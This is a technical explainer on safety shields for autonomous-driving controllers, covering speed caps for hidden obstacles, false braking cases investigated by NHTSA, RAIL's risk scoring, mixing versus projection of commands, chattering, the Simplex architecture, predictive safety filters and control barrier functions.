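Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026), in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, simulated a car approaching a crest with a target speed of 15 m/s. The shape of the road cuts the view ahead from 50 metres to 15. The car can brake at 5 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds, so it needs 25.5 metres to stop from its target speed. The cap for a 15-metre view is 11.3 m/s. They compared three versions of a planner:

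- The first took no account of hidden objects and could not stop for a stationary car behind the crest.
- The second had a safety filter that checked for hidden cars. For two seconds the filter changed nothing, and then it braked hard whether or not there was a car. If the road was empty, the planner then accelerated rapidly until the filter restricted it again.
- The third allowed for the coming loss of view, slowed down early and did not need the filter.

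A speed cap can produce the same early, gentle slowing if a map shows where the crest is. With a comfortable deceleration of 1.5 m/s² in the formula, the car would start slowing about 32 metres before the point where the 11.3 m/s cap applies.

Other vehicles also block the view, and no map shows where they will be. Nyberg and colleagues describe three collisions involving Waymo's driverless cars in 2023 and 2024 in which a bus, a delivery truck or an SUV hid the other road user. Each hidden road user was moving, and the formula √(2ad) does not account for that movement. If a second car may come the other way along a narrow lane, and both drivers brake equally hard from the same speed, each has only half the visible distance to stop in. With a 20-metre view, this lowers the maximum safe speed from 12.6 m/s to 8.9 m/s.

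Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a car could never pull out beside a building if it had to assume the worst about every hidden space. Another car could be approaching from the hidden part of the main road fast enough to hit it, however far away that part is. RSS therefore lets the car assume that hidden traffic keeps below a certain speed. On motorways, where the vehicle in front blocks the view, RSS also lets the car assume that this vehicle keeps a safe distance from whatever is in front of it. Without that assumption, a car 30 metres behind a truck would be capped at 15.5 m/s in case there was a stationary object just beyond the truck's rear bumper. The assumption fails when the truck swerves at the last moment and reveals a stopped car.

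Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments*, agree that guarding against every hidden road user may be impossible or far too cautious. They propose keeping the probability of harm from them within a chosen tolerance. This approach accounts for rare dangers that RSS would exclude by assumption, but it requires an estimate of how often people and vehicles appear from behind obstacles.

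### Caps for legal limits and doubtful sensor data

The simplest cap is based on the speed limit. Rule R2 of the guard reduces the throttle when the car's speed is near an urban limit and, if the car is above the limit, brakes mildly until the speed is legal again. Hard braking would make little sense because slightly exceeding a limit is rarely an emergency.

Uncertainty in the sensor data is harder to convert into a speed cap. One method is to assume a shorter sensing range. If rain makes detections beyond 50 metres unreliable, a car with a nominal range of 100 metres should use d = 50, which lowers the cap from 26.4 to 18.1 m/s with a half-second delay. To handle imperfect perception, Nyberg and colleagues similarly suggest shrinking the field of view slightly and treating its outer edge as hidden.

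Yang and colleagues add a margin to the RSS distance. A vision-language model, a neural network that can describe images in words, labels the road surface, the weather, the time of day and the street lighting from the front camera every two seconds. Fixed tables turn the first label into a friction coefficient and the others into an observability score o between 0 and 1. The extra distance is

(d₀ + τv)(1 − o)^α,

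where d₀ is a fixed buffer, τ is a buffer in seconds and α lies between 0 and 1. They state that a moderate loss of visibility adds only a little distance. But an exponent below 1 has the opposite effect. With α = 0.5, a score of 0.75 already adds half the full buffer. The formula is more cautious than its description, though not less safe.

*Driving Through Uncertainty* (2025) gives a language model more control. Parts of the camera image are blacked out, and the model infers what might be there and sets the limits itself. In one example, it set a top speed of 40 km/h, a maximum deceleration of 3 m/s² and a minimum braking distance of 25 metres. These limits happen to be consistent, since a car at 40 km/h needs 20.6 metres to stop at that rate, and the remaining 4.4 metres allow about 0.4 seconds to react. A shield should not rely on the model to choose consistent limits, so it would be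 safer to take only the usable distance and the braking rate from the model and calculate the speed from them.

The guard's red-light rule, R3, scales its restriction by the network's confidence that the light is red. This avoids sudden stops for uncertain detections, but the car needs more distance to stop if the light really is red. Suppose the car is 20 metres from the stop line at 12.6 m/s, the cap without delay. If it brakes at half strength for the first 10 metres and then fully, it crosses the line at 6.3 m/s, so a graded response needs to begin earlier than a full one.

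### When the car is already too fast

A cap can fall faster than the car can slow down. A pedestrian may appear, fog may set in, or the sensors may lose half their range. Blocking the throttle is then not enough, because at u = 0 the example car just keeps its speed. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues turn the difference between the actual speed v and the cap v_stop into a ceiling:

u ≤ (v_stop − v) / v_comfort,

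limited to the range from −1 to +1. If the car is below the cap, the ceiling is positive and may have no effect. Above the cap it is negative, so the car brakes, and a smaller v_comfort makes it brake harder for the same excess.

This rule reacts late if the cap assumes the car's full braking capacity. With a stationary obstacle ahead, a car exactly at v_stop needs to brake fully at once, but the formula gives an acceleration ceiling of 0. Braking builds up only as the car exceeds the falling cap. In a step-by-step calculation with the car at 12.6 m/s and 20 metres from the obstacle, v_comfort = 2 m/s and a policy that would keep its speed, the car still reaches the obstacle at about 6 m/s.

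Computing v_stop with weaker braking than the car can deliver fixes this. If the formula assumes 2 m/s², the rule starts to act 40 metres away and the car arrives at about 2 m/s. Subtracting a 1.5-metre buffer from d is then enough for the car to stop in time. The guard subtracts a buffer and uses conservative braking rates, but the paper does not give their values.

If the car is going too fast to stop within d even under full braking, it has left the safe set, and the ceiling can only reduce the speed of the impact.

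### Braking for an obstacle that is not there

All these rules trigger braking based on sensor data, and sensors sometimes detect objects that do not exist. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has investigated the resulting false braking in cars and trucks.

NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closed a four-year investigation of about 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars. There were about 25,900 reports of unexpected braking, excluding duplicates. Drivers typically described losing 10 to 20 miles per hour within one to three seconds at motorway speed, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. The braking came from cruise control and Autopilot, not from the separate emergency braking system. Some of the data matched Tesla's switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021. NHTSA found no collisions. New reports fell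 to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025, after Tesla changed the software. NHTSA closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, but stated that the closure was not a finding that no defect exists.

The second case looks more serious. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) covers about 250,000 Daimler trucks whose emergency braking may misidentify an object and stop the vehicle unexpectedly. Of 347 reports, 24 involved a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a fatality. Daimler told NHTSA that the vast majority of false activations are very short and reduce speed by 5 miles per hour. In October 2025, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis. The reports may relate to the alleged defect, but NHTSA has not established that false braking caused each crash.

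An attacker can also create a false obstacle. Wasif and colleagues simulated a fake object 4 metres ahead in the laser scanner's data, in five-second bursts. The speed cap for an obstacle 4 metres away is 5.7 m/s. A shield that relied on the scanner could brake the car from 20 m/s to that speed in 3.6 seconds, within a single burst.

Designers reduce false braking in several ways, each with a drawback. *Analyzing the performance of a V2X-enhanced braking system in real-world crash situations* (2025) describes a system that delays braking until the last moment at which it can still prevent the crash. This gives a false detection more time to disappear, but leaves no margin for a real obstacle if the road is wetter than expected. The system also does not brake if the driver is accelerating. Tesla drivers, too, typically overrode the false braking with the accelerator, but a driverless car has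 nobody to do this.

Requiring two sensors to agree is another option. Suppose each of two sensors misses 1% of real obstacles and reports a false one in 1% of clear scenes, and their errors are independent. If either sensor can trigger the brakes, the system misses only 0.01% of obstacles but brakes falsely in about 2% of clear scenes. If both must agree, it misses about 2% of obstacles and brakes falsely in 0.01% of clear scenes. R1 uses the first arrangement and relies on its corridor to remove many of the false detections, though the corridor would not remove one in the middle of the lane.

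### A vehicle close behind

Whether false braking causes a crash depends largely on the vehicle behind. Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 20 m/s with a gap of 10 metres, and the driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the example car brakes fully, at 4 m/s², the vehicle behind hits it at about 3.7 m/s. If a ceiling of −0.5 limits the shield's braking to 2 m/s², the gap never falls below 6.6 metres.

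If the obstacle is real, the same ceiling doubles the stopping distance from 50 to 100 metres. Full braking is then usually better, even with a vehicle close behind, because being hit from behind at low speed does less damage than driving into a stationary object at high speed. Moderate braking is useful only if it starts early, when there is still time to find out whether the obstacle is real.

None of the guard's rules accounts for traffic behind the car. RSS omits it deliberately, because a car that also had to speed up for someone approaching fast from behind could face contradictory demands when the car in front brakes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues instead make the rear driver responsible for the gap, and in return the front car may not brake harder than b_front. This rule does not protect the passengers from a driver who follows too closely.

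### A cap far below the speed of traffic

A cap of 40 km/h may suit town driving when a car's camera is damaged. On a motorway where other cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), they would approach the capped car at almost 19 m/s. To avoid hitting it, a driver who needs one second to react and brakes at 4 m/s² must notice the difference in speed at least 64 metres away.

How the car slows to the cap also matters. At 1 m/s², the car takes 19 seconds and about 390 metres to slow from 30 m/s to 40 km/h, which gives other drivers time to adapt. For much of that distance, however, it is going faster than its sensors justify. Full braking needs only 97 metres but may surprise the driver behind. A designer has to weigh the risk of an unseen obstacle against the risk from following traffic, and the formula for v includes only the first. If the sensor fault persists, the car should probably leave the motorway,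 which requires more than a speed cap.

### A pedestrian the cap does not protect

A speed cap limits a car's speed but not its path, so a car that obeys a 30 km/h cap can still hit a pedestrian at that speed.

Suppose the car is travelling at 12 m/s, just under the 12.6 m/s cap for a 20-metre view. A pedestrian 20 metres ahead is walking towards the lane at 1.5 m/s and is 2 metres from the car's path. If the shield brakes now, the car stops after 18 metres. If it waits to brake until the pedestrian is in the path, 1.3 seconds later, the car has 4 metres left and reaches the pedestrian at 10.6 m/s, even though it never exceeded the original cap.

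The shield therefore needs a rule that predicts where the pedestrian will be. The guard's rule R4 acts when a pedestrian is in the crossing corridor or about to enter it, and calculates the stopping speed from the worst-case closing speed. RSS defines the space a pedestrian may need. For someone standing on a residential road, this is a circle with a radius of 50 centimetres, assuming a half-second response time and 2 m/s² for both acceleration and braking. The car must be able to stop outside that circle. For someone running at 10 km/h, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give about 15 metres, though the same parameters yield only about 5 metres.

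RSS makes exceptions where the car has priority. If a pedestrian waits at a red light, the car may assume they will stay on the pavement and may pass at normal speed. It has to brake if they step out at a safe distance, but it is not responsible for a collision if they step out too late. A car may also assume that a child hidden behind a parked car will not run into the road. Otherwise, to stop for a child who appears 5 metres ahead, with a reaction time of half a second, it would have to pass every row of parked cars at no more than 4.6 m/s (17 km/h).

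## When a transform acts and how strongly

A steering guard, brake bias or speed cap turns the policy's command a into a safer command ã. The system must also decide when to use ã and how much weight to give it. With switching, the system executes a until a trigger fires, and ã from then on. With mixing, it executes a weighted average, u = (1 − α)a + αã, where the authority α runs from 0 to 1. With projection, it executes the command nearest to a that satisfies all limits, so it needs no separate ã.

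Suppose avoiding an obstacle requires a longitudinal command of −0.5 or less. The policy proposes +0.8, and a brake bias returns −0.6. Switching executes −0.6 and projection executes −0.5, so both satisfy the limit. Mixing with α = 0.5 executes +0.1, so the car accelerates towards the obstacle.

*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) says that most existing filters replace or project actions, and that researchers have paid little attention to this part of the design. RAIL, whose example shields are a steering guard, a brake bias and a speed cap, mixes actions instead.

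### RAIL's risk score

Ten times a second, RAIL computes three cues, each between 0 and 1. Wasif and colleagues define them as follows:

- The curvature cue compares the curvature of the planned path with that of the path the car is actually driving. A lasting difference suggests a steering fault or an attacker injecting steering commands.
- The collision cue is exp(−TTC / T), where TTC is the time to collision and T sets the time scale. It is 1 at contact and falls towards 0 as the TTC grows.
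- The LiDAR cue measures how unusual the laser scanner's 72 distances are compared with clean data. It should rise when someone spoofs or blinds the scanner.

RAIL combines the cues r₁, r₂ and r₃ into a risk score:

R = 1 − (1 − w₁r₁)(1 − w₂r₂)(1 − w₃r₃).

This form is called a noisy-OR. If three independent alarms had probabilities w₁r₁, w₂r₂ and w₃r₃ of going off, R would be the probability that at least one did. The published weights are 0.3 for curvature, 0.4 for collision and 0.3 for LiDAR. RAIL changes the policy's command only when R exceeds a threshold of 0.3.

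| Curvature cue | Collision cue | LiDAR cue | Score R | Exceeds 0.3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | No |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.40 | Yes |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | No |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.51 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.706 | Yes |

Alone, the curvature cue or the LiDAR cue can raise the score only to the threshold, not above it, so a complete steering failure would not trigger a shield unless another cue was above zero. Wasif and colleagues chose the noisy-OR because they wanted one strong anomaly to be enough to raise the score and expected a sum to underestimate the risk. But for the same weights, a noisy-OR is never higher than the weighted sum. With all three cues at 1, the sum is 1 and the noisy-OR is 0.706. The problem comes from requiring the weights to add up to 1. If each weight were 0.9, any single cue could raise the score to 0.9.

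Another problem is that the printed formula for the curvature cue contradicts the text, which describes the cue as near zero for small errors. The formula divides the absolute difference in curvature by a maximum, then applies the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Since the input is never negative, the cue is always at least σ(0) = 0.5. If both curvatures stay within the maximum, the cue is also at most σ(2) ≈ 0.88.

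This affects when the car reacts to an obstacle. Suppose T is 3 seconds and the LiDAR cue is 0. The score then passes 0.3 when the TTC drops below 0.9 seconds if the curvature cue is 0, or below 2.5 seconds if it is 0.5. At 10 m/s, the example car must start braking at a TTC of 1.25 seconds to stop before a stationary obstacle, so only the second trigger is early enough. The experiments probably used a different version of the cue, because one tested variant has an average score of 0.12 and the printed formula cannot give less than 0.15.

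### How RAIL picks a transform

When the score is above the threshold, a contextual bandit picks the transform. A contextual bandit is a learning method that chooses one of several options based on the current situation, then observes only that option's result. Here the situation is the list of cues c = (r₁, r₂, r₃). Each transform k has three learned weights θ_k, and its suitability z_k is the sum of the cues, each multiplied by its weight. The bandit picks transform k with probability proportional to e^(z_k).

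Suppose the curvature cue is 0.5, the collision cue is 0.9 and the LiDAR cue is 0.1. The steering guard has a weight of 2 for curvature, the brake bias has a weight of 2 for collision and the speed cap has a weight of 2 for LiDAR. All other weights are 0. The suitabilities are then 1.0, 1.8 and 0.2, which give selection probabilities of 27%, 61% and 12%. RAIL would select the steering guard or the speed cap about four times in ten, even with a collision imminent.

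Wasif and colleagues sample in this way partly to prevent rapid switching between transforms. But if the bandit drew afresh in every cycle, it would change transforms in 54% of cycles with these probabilities. Wasif and colleagues also reduce the randomness as training goes on. Multiplying all the suitabilities by four, for example, would raise the brake bias's probability to 96% and cut changes to about 8% of cycles.

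The chosen transform scores 1 if the human supervisor does not take over within a set time, and 0 otherwise. RAIL subtracts a small penalty that grows with the difference between a and ã, to discourage larger corrections than necessary. It then updates the bandit by moving only the chosen transform's weights in the direction of c, in proportion to the resulting score.

This signal is easy to collect but is a poor measure of whether the transform helped. If RAIL applies the speed cap during a false alarm and nothing happens, the cap still scores almost 1, so RAIL becomes more likely to choose it in similar situations. By the stated rule, even a crash counts as a success if the supervisor did not anticipate it and so never took over. A driverless car without a supervisor would need a different signal.

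### Mixing can cancel the correction

Before computing α, RAIL smooths the score with an exponential moving average, which moves a fixed fraction of the way towards each new value. A rate limiter also limits changes from one cycle to the next. Both make the ride smoother but delay the response. If the fraction is 10% and the score jumps from 0.1 to 0.5, the average passes 0.3 only on the seventh cycle, 0.6 seconds after the unsmoothed score did. At 20 m/s, the car travels 12 metres in that time.

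Wasif and colleagues state that α grows with risk, but they give no formula for it. The choice matters a great deal. With a = +0.8 and ã = −0.6, the mix is 0.8 − 1.4α. The car stops accelerating only when α reaches 0.57, and satisfies a limit of −0.5 only when α reaches 0.93. In general, bringing the mix down to a limit L requires

α ≥ (a − L) / (a − ã).

If α equalled the risk score, a collision cue of 1 on its own would give α = 0.4 and a command of +0.24, so the car would accelerate into the obstacle. With all three cues at 1, it would brake at only 0.75 m/s². A transform that returns a command exactly at the limit, as a ceiling does, needs α = 1, because with any smaller α the mix still breaks the limit.

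According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), mixing avoids the sudden change that comes with switching but has drawbacks. The two controllers may cancel each other out, or the system may settle in a state that is neither controller's target. For example, an equal mix of a policy with a target speed of 30 m/s and a speed cap of 10 m/s could settle at about 20 m/s. Proving that a mixed system is safe everywhere may also require the safe controller to intervene earlier than necessary.

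### Two safe commands and a collision

Mixing two safe commands can cause a collision. Suppose the example car is travelling at 10 m/s towards an obstacle 20 metres ahead, and has to move 2 metres to either side to miss it. In the bicycle model, a constant steering command of at least 0.08 in either direction is enough. The policy chooses −0.1 to pass on the left, and the shield chooses +0.1 to pass on the right. With α = 0.5, the mixed command is 0 and the car drives straight into the obstacle. Any α between 0.1 and 0.9 leads to a collision.

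Trautman (2016), in *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control*, describes the same failure when a human operator and an automatic system steer a robot together. If the operator's most likely route passes an obstacle on the left and the system's passes it on the right, their average may go through the obstacle. He adds that it can be very hard to predict when this will happen. His method compares combinations of several possible routes for the operator and the system, so that the system can take its second-best route if the operator prefers it. This requires a model of everyone's future movements, which is far more than a short hand-written rule contains.

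Mixing is safe for every α if both commands lie in a convex set of allowed commands. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The commands with u ≤ −0.5 form a convex set, but those with u ≤ −0.08 or u ≥ +0.08 do not, because a line between the two parts crosses the forbidden middle. The condition is of limited use because it requires the policy's command to be allowed already, in which case it needs no correction.

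If the policy's command is not allowed, the system can calculate how much authority the shield needs. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025) does this by finding the best interpolation between a nominal controller and a verified backup. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), a paper about an F-16, bases the interpolation weight on a computed safety margin. Such a scheme works only if the backup has full authority by the time the margin runs out.

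Another solution is to mix the commands first and check the result afterwards. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues, 2026) does this for a robot arm that a human operates with automatic assistance. Its mixing rule gives the assistance less weight when its command differs from the operator's. This preserves the operator's intentions, but a dangerous command may receive little correction. The framework therefore adds a solver that keeps the arm a minimum distance from obstacles, whatever the mix. In simulations and in a virtual-reality study with ten participants, the arm spent less time too close to obstacles, and task performance did not suffer.

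### Projection as a quadratic program

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues do not mix. Their guard writes the command as a point x = (u, s), where s is the steering command, and solves

minimise ½‖x − x₀‖² subject to Dx ≤ g and −1 ≤ u, s ≤ 1.

Here x₀ is the policy's command, g lists the limits from the guard's rules, and the matrix D assigns each limit to the longitudinal or the steering command. Minimising a squared distance under linear limits is a quadratic program, and standard solvers are fast enough to run in every control cycle.

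The guard leaves a command unchanged if it already satisfies the limits, because no other command is as close to it. The limits determine when the guard acts, so it needs no separate trigger. RAIL, by contrast, mixes ã into the policy's command once its score is above the threshold, even if that command was harmless.

In this guard, each rule limits only u or only s, so the guard can find the solution by clipping each number separately. Suppose the policy proposes u = +0.8 and s = 0.3, the collision rule allows u up to −0.5, the speed-limit rule allows u up to +0.4, and steering must stay within ±0.24. The guard then executes u = −0.5 and s = 0.24. The rules set only upper limits on u, and none of these is below −1, so full braking (u = −1) always satisfies them.

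The solver becomes useful when a limit covers both commands at once. Tyres that brake hard have less grip left for cornering, so a designer might require −u + 2|s| ≤ 1.2. If the policy proposes u = −0.8 and s = 0.4, the nearest allowed command is u = −0.72 and s = 0.24 when steering and braking are weighted equally. If a change in steering counts four times as much in the squared distance, the answer is u = −0.6 and s = 0.3, which keeps more of the swerve but less of the braking. The designer has to choose the weights, because the formula doesn't determine which response the situation requires.

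Obstacles also produce non-convex sets of allowed commands. In the example with the obstacle 20 metres ahead, a proposal of −0.01 projects to −0.08 and a proposal of +0.01 projects to +0.08. Both results are safe, but if the policy's proposals keep changing sign near zero, the steering jumps from one side to the other. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues, 2026) projects the commands of a simple simulated vehicle among ten round obstacles. It replaces the curved limits with straight ones near the current command to obtain a quadratic program, and adds a margin for the resulting error.

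With other limits, no command may satisfy all of them, and projection then has no solution. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, reports that advanced driving systems usually combine methods. They project to correct small deviations and switch to another controller when the limits rule out the planned behaviour altogether.

### Chattering

A policy and a shield can counteract each other many times a second, which is known as chattering. *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2023) describes how the policy steers towards a limit, the filter pushes the system back, and the policy approaches the limit again.

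Suppose the example car has a speed cap of 10 m/s, the policy always proposes +0.8, and the shield switches to full braking whenever the car is above the cap. In each cycle the car gains 0.2 m/s under the policy or loses 0.4 m/s under full braking. Its speed therefore goes 9.7, 9.9, 10.1, 9.7 and so on, with one cycle of full braking every 0.3 seconds.

Hysteresis, or using different thresholds for switching on and off, slows this down. If the shield starts braking above 10 m/s and stops below 9 m/s, the bursts come every 0.9 seconds, but each lasts three cycles instead of one, and the speed varies by 1.2 m/s instead of 0.4. Hysteresis can also be based on time. *Speculative Thread Framework for Transient Management and Bumpless Transfer* (2018), a paper about digital filters, keeps a deactivated process running for a minimum period so that a noisy signal can't turn it on and off repeatedly.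 A shield could similarly keep braking for, say, half a second after the danger appears to have passed, provided the extra braking is safe.

Projection avoids the oscillation in this example. At 9.9 m/s it allows just enough acceleration to reach 10 m/s, then holds the car there. This depends on an accurate speed measurement, because an error of 0.1 m/s in either direction would make the permitted command vary between −0.25 and +0.4.

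Projection can also chatter when it considers only the next step. On a small Crazyflie drone, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found that a standard one-step filter caused oscillations averaging 16.3 centimetres near a position limit. Their filter simulates what the policy would do over the next ten steps and minimises all the corrections together, so it intervenes earlier, which reduced the oscillations to 3.6 centimetres. It needs a model of the drone and has to run the policy several times per cycle, which takes more computation than a hand-written rule.

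A simpler remedy is to penalise every change in the command. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues reject this for most purposes because it also alters rapid commands that are safe. But they still regard chattering as a safety problem as well as a matter of comfort. The model behind a filter's guarantee may be inaccurate for very rapid changes in the command, so chattering near a limit can push the system past that limit.

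### Late or gradual intervention

A shield can act only at the last moment or start earlier with small corrections. Suppose the example car is approaching a barrier at 10 m/s and the policy keeps proposing u = 0. The margin is the distance to the barrier minus the 12.5 metres the car needs to stop. A last-resort filter does nothing until another cycle at u = 0 would make the margin negative, and then brakes fully. A gradual filter makes the smallest correction that keeps the margin from shrinking by more than 30% in one cycle.

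| Distance to barrier | Last-resort filter | Gradual filter |
|---|---|---|
| 15 m | no braking | 25% braking |
| 14 m | no braking | 46% |
| 13 m | 100% braking | 62% |
| 12 m | 100% | 72% |
| 11 m | 100% | 80% |

The gradual filter starts two metres earlier than the last-resort filter and never changes the braking by more than a quarter of full strength at once. This gives passengers and following drivers more warning. But like projection in the earlier barrier example, it uses almost the whole margin, while the last-resort filter leaves half a metre. A designer who chooses gradual intervention should therefore add a fixed buffer to the stopping distance.

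*Safety with Agency* (Lidard et al., 2025) compared the two approaches with 83 human drivers in the racing simulator Assetto Corsa. A neural network estimated two quantities, V and Q. V is the smallest future distance to the edge of the track or to another car if the best possible driver took over now. Q is the same distance if that driver took over after the human's next command. The last-resort filter gave the human full control while V was above zero, and otherwise replaced the human's command entirely. The "human-centred" filter changed the command as little as possible while keeping Q at or above 0.7V. Both filters used the same network, so the comparison shows the effect of how they intervened.

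The participants, unpaid staff and students at a university, drove on a simulated Silverstone circuit with one opponent. The researchers divided them into three groups with similar driving experience, with 29 people using each of the two filters and 25 using none. Everyone drove for five minutes without help, ten minutes under their group's condition, and another five minutes without help. They knew only that they might receive assistance during the middle session.

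The human-centred filter intervened more often than the last-resort filter (30.3% of the session against 19.7%) but changed the driver's command less on average (0.184 against 0.305). Its drivers felt more in control, found the ride smoother and were more satisfied than those with the last-resort filter. They also left the track significantly less often than drivers without a filter. They had fewer accidents than the last-resort group, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the study did not show that gradual intervention is safer than late intervention. In the final session, both groups that had used a filter lapped slightly more slowly than the group that had not. This difference was not significant either, but Oh and colleagues suggest that drivers may have come to rely on the assistance.

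Only part of this result applies to a learned policy, because it has no feeling of control to lose. In a further test, Oh and colleagues replaced the human driver with a policy trained to overtake and varied the factor, previously set to 0.7, between 0 and 0.9. Higher values gave a smoother ride but changed the policy's commands more. When they gave equal weight to smooth commands, low jerk and small corrections, the best value was 0.7, which they had already chosen by trying the filter themselves.

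The human-centred filter tests 2,000 points on the straight line between the driver's command and the fallback's command for safety, and executes the passing point closest to the driver's command. Oh and colleagues had first tried searching all possible commands for the nearest safe one, but the safety results were unsatisfactory because the network's estimates contain errors. In effect the filter mixes the two commands, but it recalculates α in every cycle and checks the mix before using it. If no milder correction passes, it executes the fallback's command in full, so it still depends on a good fallback.

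## What makes a fallback safe

A fallback is safe in a given state if following it from there avoids harm indefinitely. Whether full braking is safe therefore depends on the car's state. For the example car at 10 m/s, full braking is safe 13 metres from a barrier but too late at 12 metres.

Let S be the set of states from which the fallback avoids harm indefinitely. The shield accepts a command only if the car will still be in S afterwards, and otherwise executes the fallback. A car that starts in S therefore never leaves it. Accepted commands keep it in S because the shield has checked them, and the fallback keeps it in S because the car can safely continue the manoeuvre from every state it reaches along the way.

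The argument holds for any policy, even one that outputs random commands. But the shield must correctly predict where each command leads and act while the fallback still works.

S depends on the fallback. At 20 m/s the example car needs 50 metres to stop, but on a dry road it could swerve around a narrow obstacle in about 15 metres. A shield that falls back on swerving can therefore wait longer before intervening, provided the next lane stays free. A shield with both fallbacks can accept a command if either would still work afterwards.

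### The Simplex architecture

Engineers were already pairing untrusted controllers with trusted ones in the 1990s. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) described the Simplex architecture, which lets factories and defence systems replace control software while it is running. They recount how a plant rejected a proven process improvement because the technician who had programmed the controllers had left, and the last attempt to change the code had halted production.

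The standard protection at the time was to run copies of a program on several computers and use the majority's output. Voting does not catch design errors, because every copy has the same ones. It also makes upgrades difficult. If a minority of the computers run the new version, the others always outvote it, and if a majority run it, a bug in it can bring down the system.

Simplex instead uses programs whose outputs may differ as long as each meets the safety requirements. Sha and colleagues compare this to the oxygen masks on an aircraft, which can keep passengers alive without the pressurised air system. The University of Illinois course slides *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, based on Sha's, show a safety check that switches from a complex, better-performing controller to a simple, highly reliable one.

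Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex more generally as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. For example, a fast but untrusted program sorts a list, and a short check tests whether the result is in order and contains the same items. If the check fails, a simple, proven program sorts the original list again.

A car cannot return to its original state and try again, so its check has to come before the command takes effect. Sha and colleagues divide a system's states into operational states, mishap states (which involve damage or injury) and hazardous states in between. They define the safety margin as the shortest distance between the operational and mishap states, such as the distance to the edge of a cliff. Distance alone is not enough for a moving car, so the switching rule has to use the set S, which takes speed into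 account.

### Predictive safety filters

One way to check whether a state is in S is to look for an escape plan. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, call this a predictive safety filter. In every cycle, the filter solves an optimisation problem for a sequence of N commands. The sequence must satisfy three conditions:

1. The predicted states follow from the model of the machine.
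2. All states and commands stay within their limits.
3. The last state lies in a terminal set, a small set of states in which a known controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely.

The filter selects a valid plan whose first command is as close as possible to the policy's proposal. If the proposal can begin a valid plan, the filter leaves it unchanged. The filter executes only the first command, then makes a new plan in the next cycle.

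When the filter cannot find a new full-length plan, it can still use the rest of the last valid one, so it shortens its planning horizon by one step each time. If this continues, the machine reaches the terminal set and the known controller takes over. *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2018) applies the same principle to linear models, where the system follows the previous backup plan whenever a new command fails the test.

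The planning horizon must be long enough for the fallback to reach the terminal set. Suppose the terminal set for the example car consists of all stationary states, and the filter plans 20 cycles, or 2 seconds, ahead. The first command may come from the policy, which leaves 19 cycles of braking. That can slow the car by at most 7.6 m/s, so the filter would limit the car to 7.6 m/s (27 km/h) even on an empty road. A 4-second horizon would raise this limit to 15.6 m/s but require more computation.

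Wabersich and Zeilinger compare the filter to a driver-assistance system that can overrule a student driver. That system only has to keep the car safe, which is generally easier than finding the best policy. In *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021), for example, the filter allows a command if the car can still follow some trajectory within the track boundaries afterwards.

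A backup plan can fail if the model used to compute it is wrong. Wabersich and Zeilinger also give a version for models learned from data. It surrounds the planned path with a tube that widens with each step and contains the true path with a chosen probability. The plan must keep the whole tube within the limits. This guarantees that the machine satisfies all limits at all times with at least that probability. The guarantee covers errors in the learned model, but a pedestrian who steps out after the last valid plan was ready can still make that plan unsafe.

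### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function replaces the search for a plan with a formula. It is a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. Its rate of change has to satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(h) = γh with a positive constant γ. The safety margin h may then shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. It never falls faster than e^(−γt), so it stays positive. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, prove that any sufficiently smooth controller that satisfies the condition keeps the system in the safe set.

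A function h is a control barrier function only if, in every state, some available command satisfies the condition. The distance to the obstacle, d, does not meet this requirement. If h = d, then dh/dt = −v and the condition becomes v ≤ γd. With γ = 1 per second, a car 20 metres from a wall could travel at 20 m/s. To keep satisfying the condition, it would then have to brake at 20 m/s², which is five times the example car's maximum braking.

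Ames and colleagues describe a way to obtain a suitable h from a fallback. They simulate an evasive manoeuvre, such as hard braking, and set h to the smallest safety margin that occurs during it. If the manoeuvre is full braking at a and the margin is the gap to a stationary obstacle, the smallest gap is the one left when the car stops:

h = d − v²/(2a).

The function is therefore positive exactly when the fallback stops the car with room to spare.

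### A brake bias derived from a proof

The formula for h turns into a limit on acceleration in three steps. The gap shrinks at the car's speed, so dd/dt = −v. If the car's acceleration is w, negative when braking, the chain rule gives

dh/dt = −v − vw/a.

The barrier condition then requires −v − vw/a ≥ −γh. Solving for w gives

w ≤ a(γh/v − 1).

With v = 10 m/s, d = 20 m and a = 4 m/s², the margin h is 7.5 metres. If γ = 1, then w ≤ 4 × (0.75 − 1) = −1 m/s², so the car must brake at 1 m/s² or more. The corresponding longitudinal command is −0.25.

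This is a brake bias in the form of a ceiling. A hand-written ceiling has a fixed value and a separate trigger, whereas this one follows from the distance and speed. As long as h is not negative, it never requires more than full braking, so the car can always brake hard enough to stay within it.

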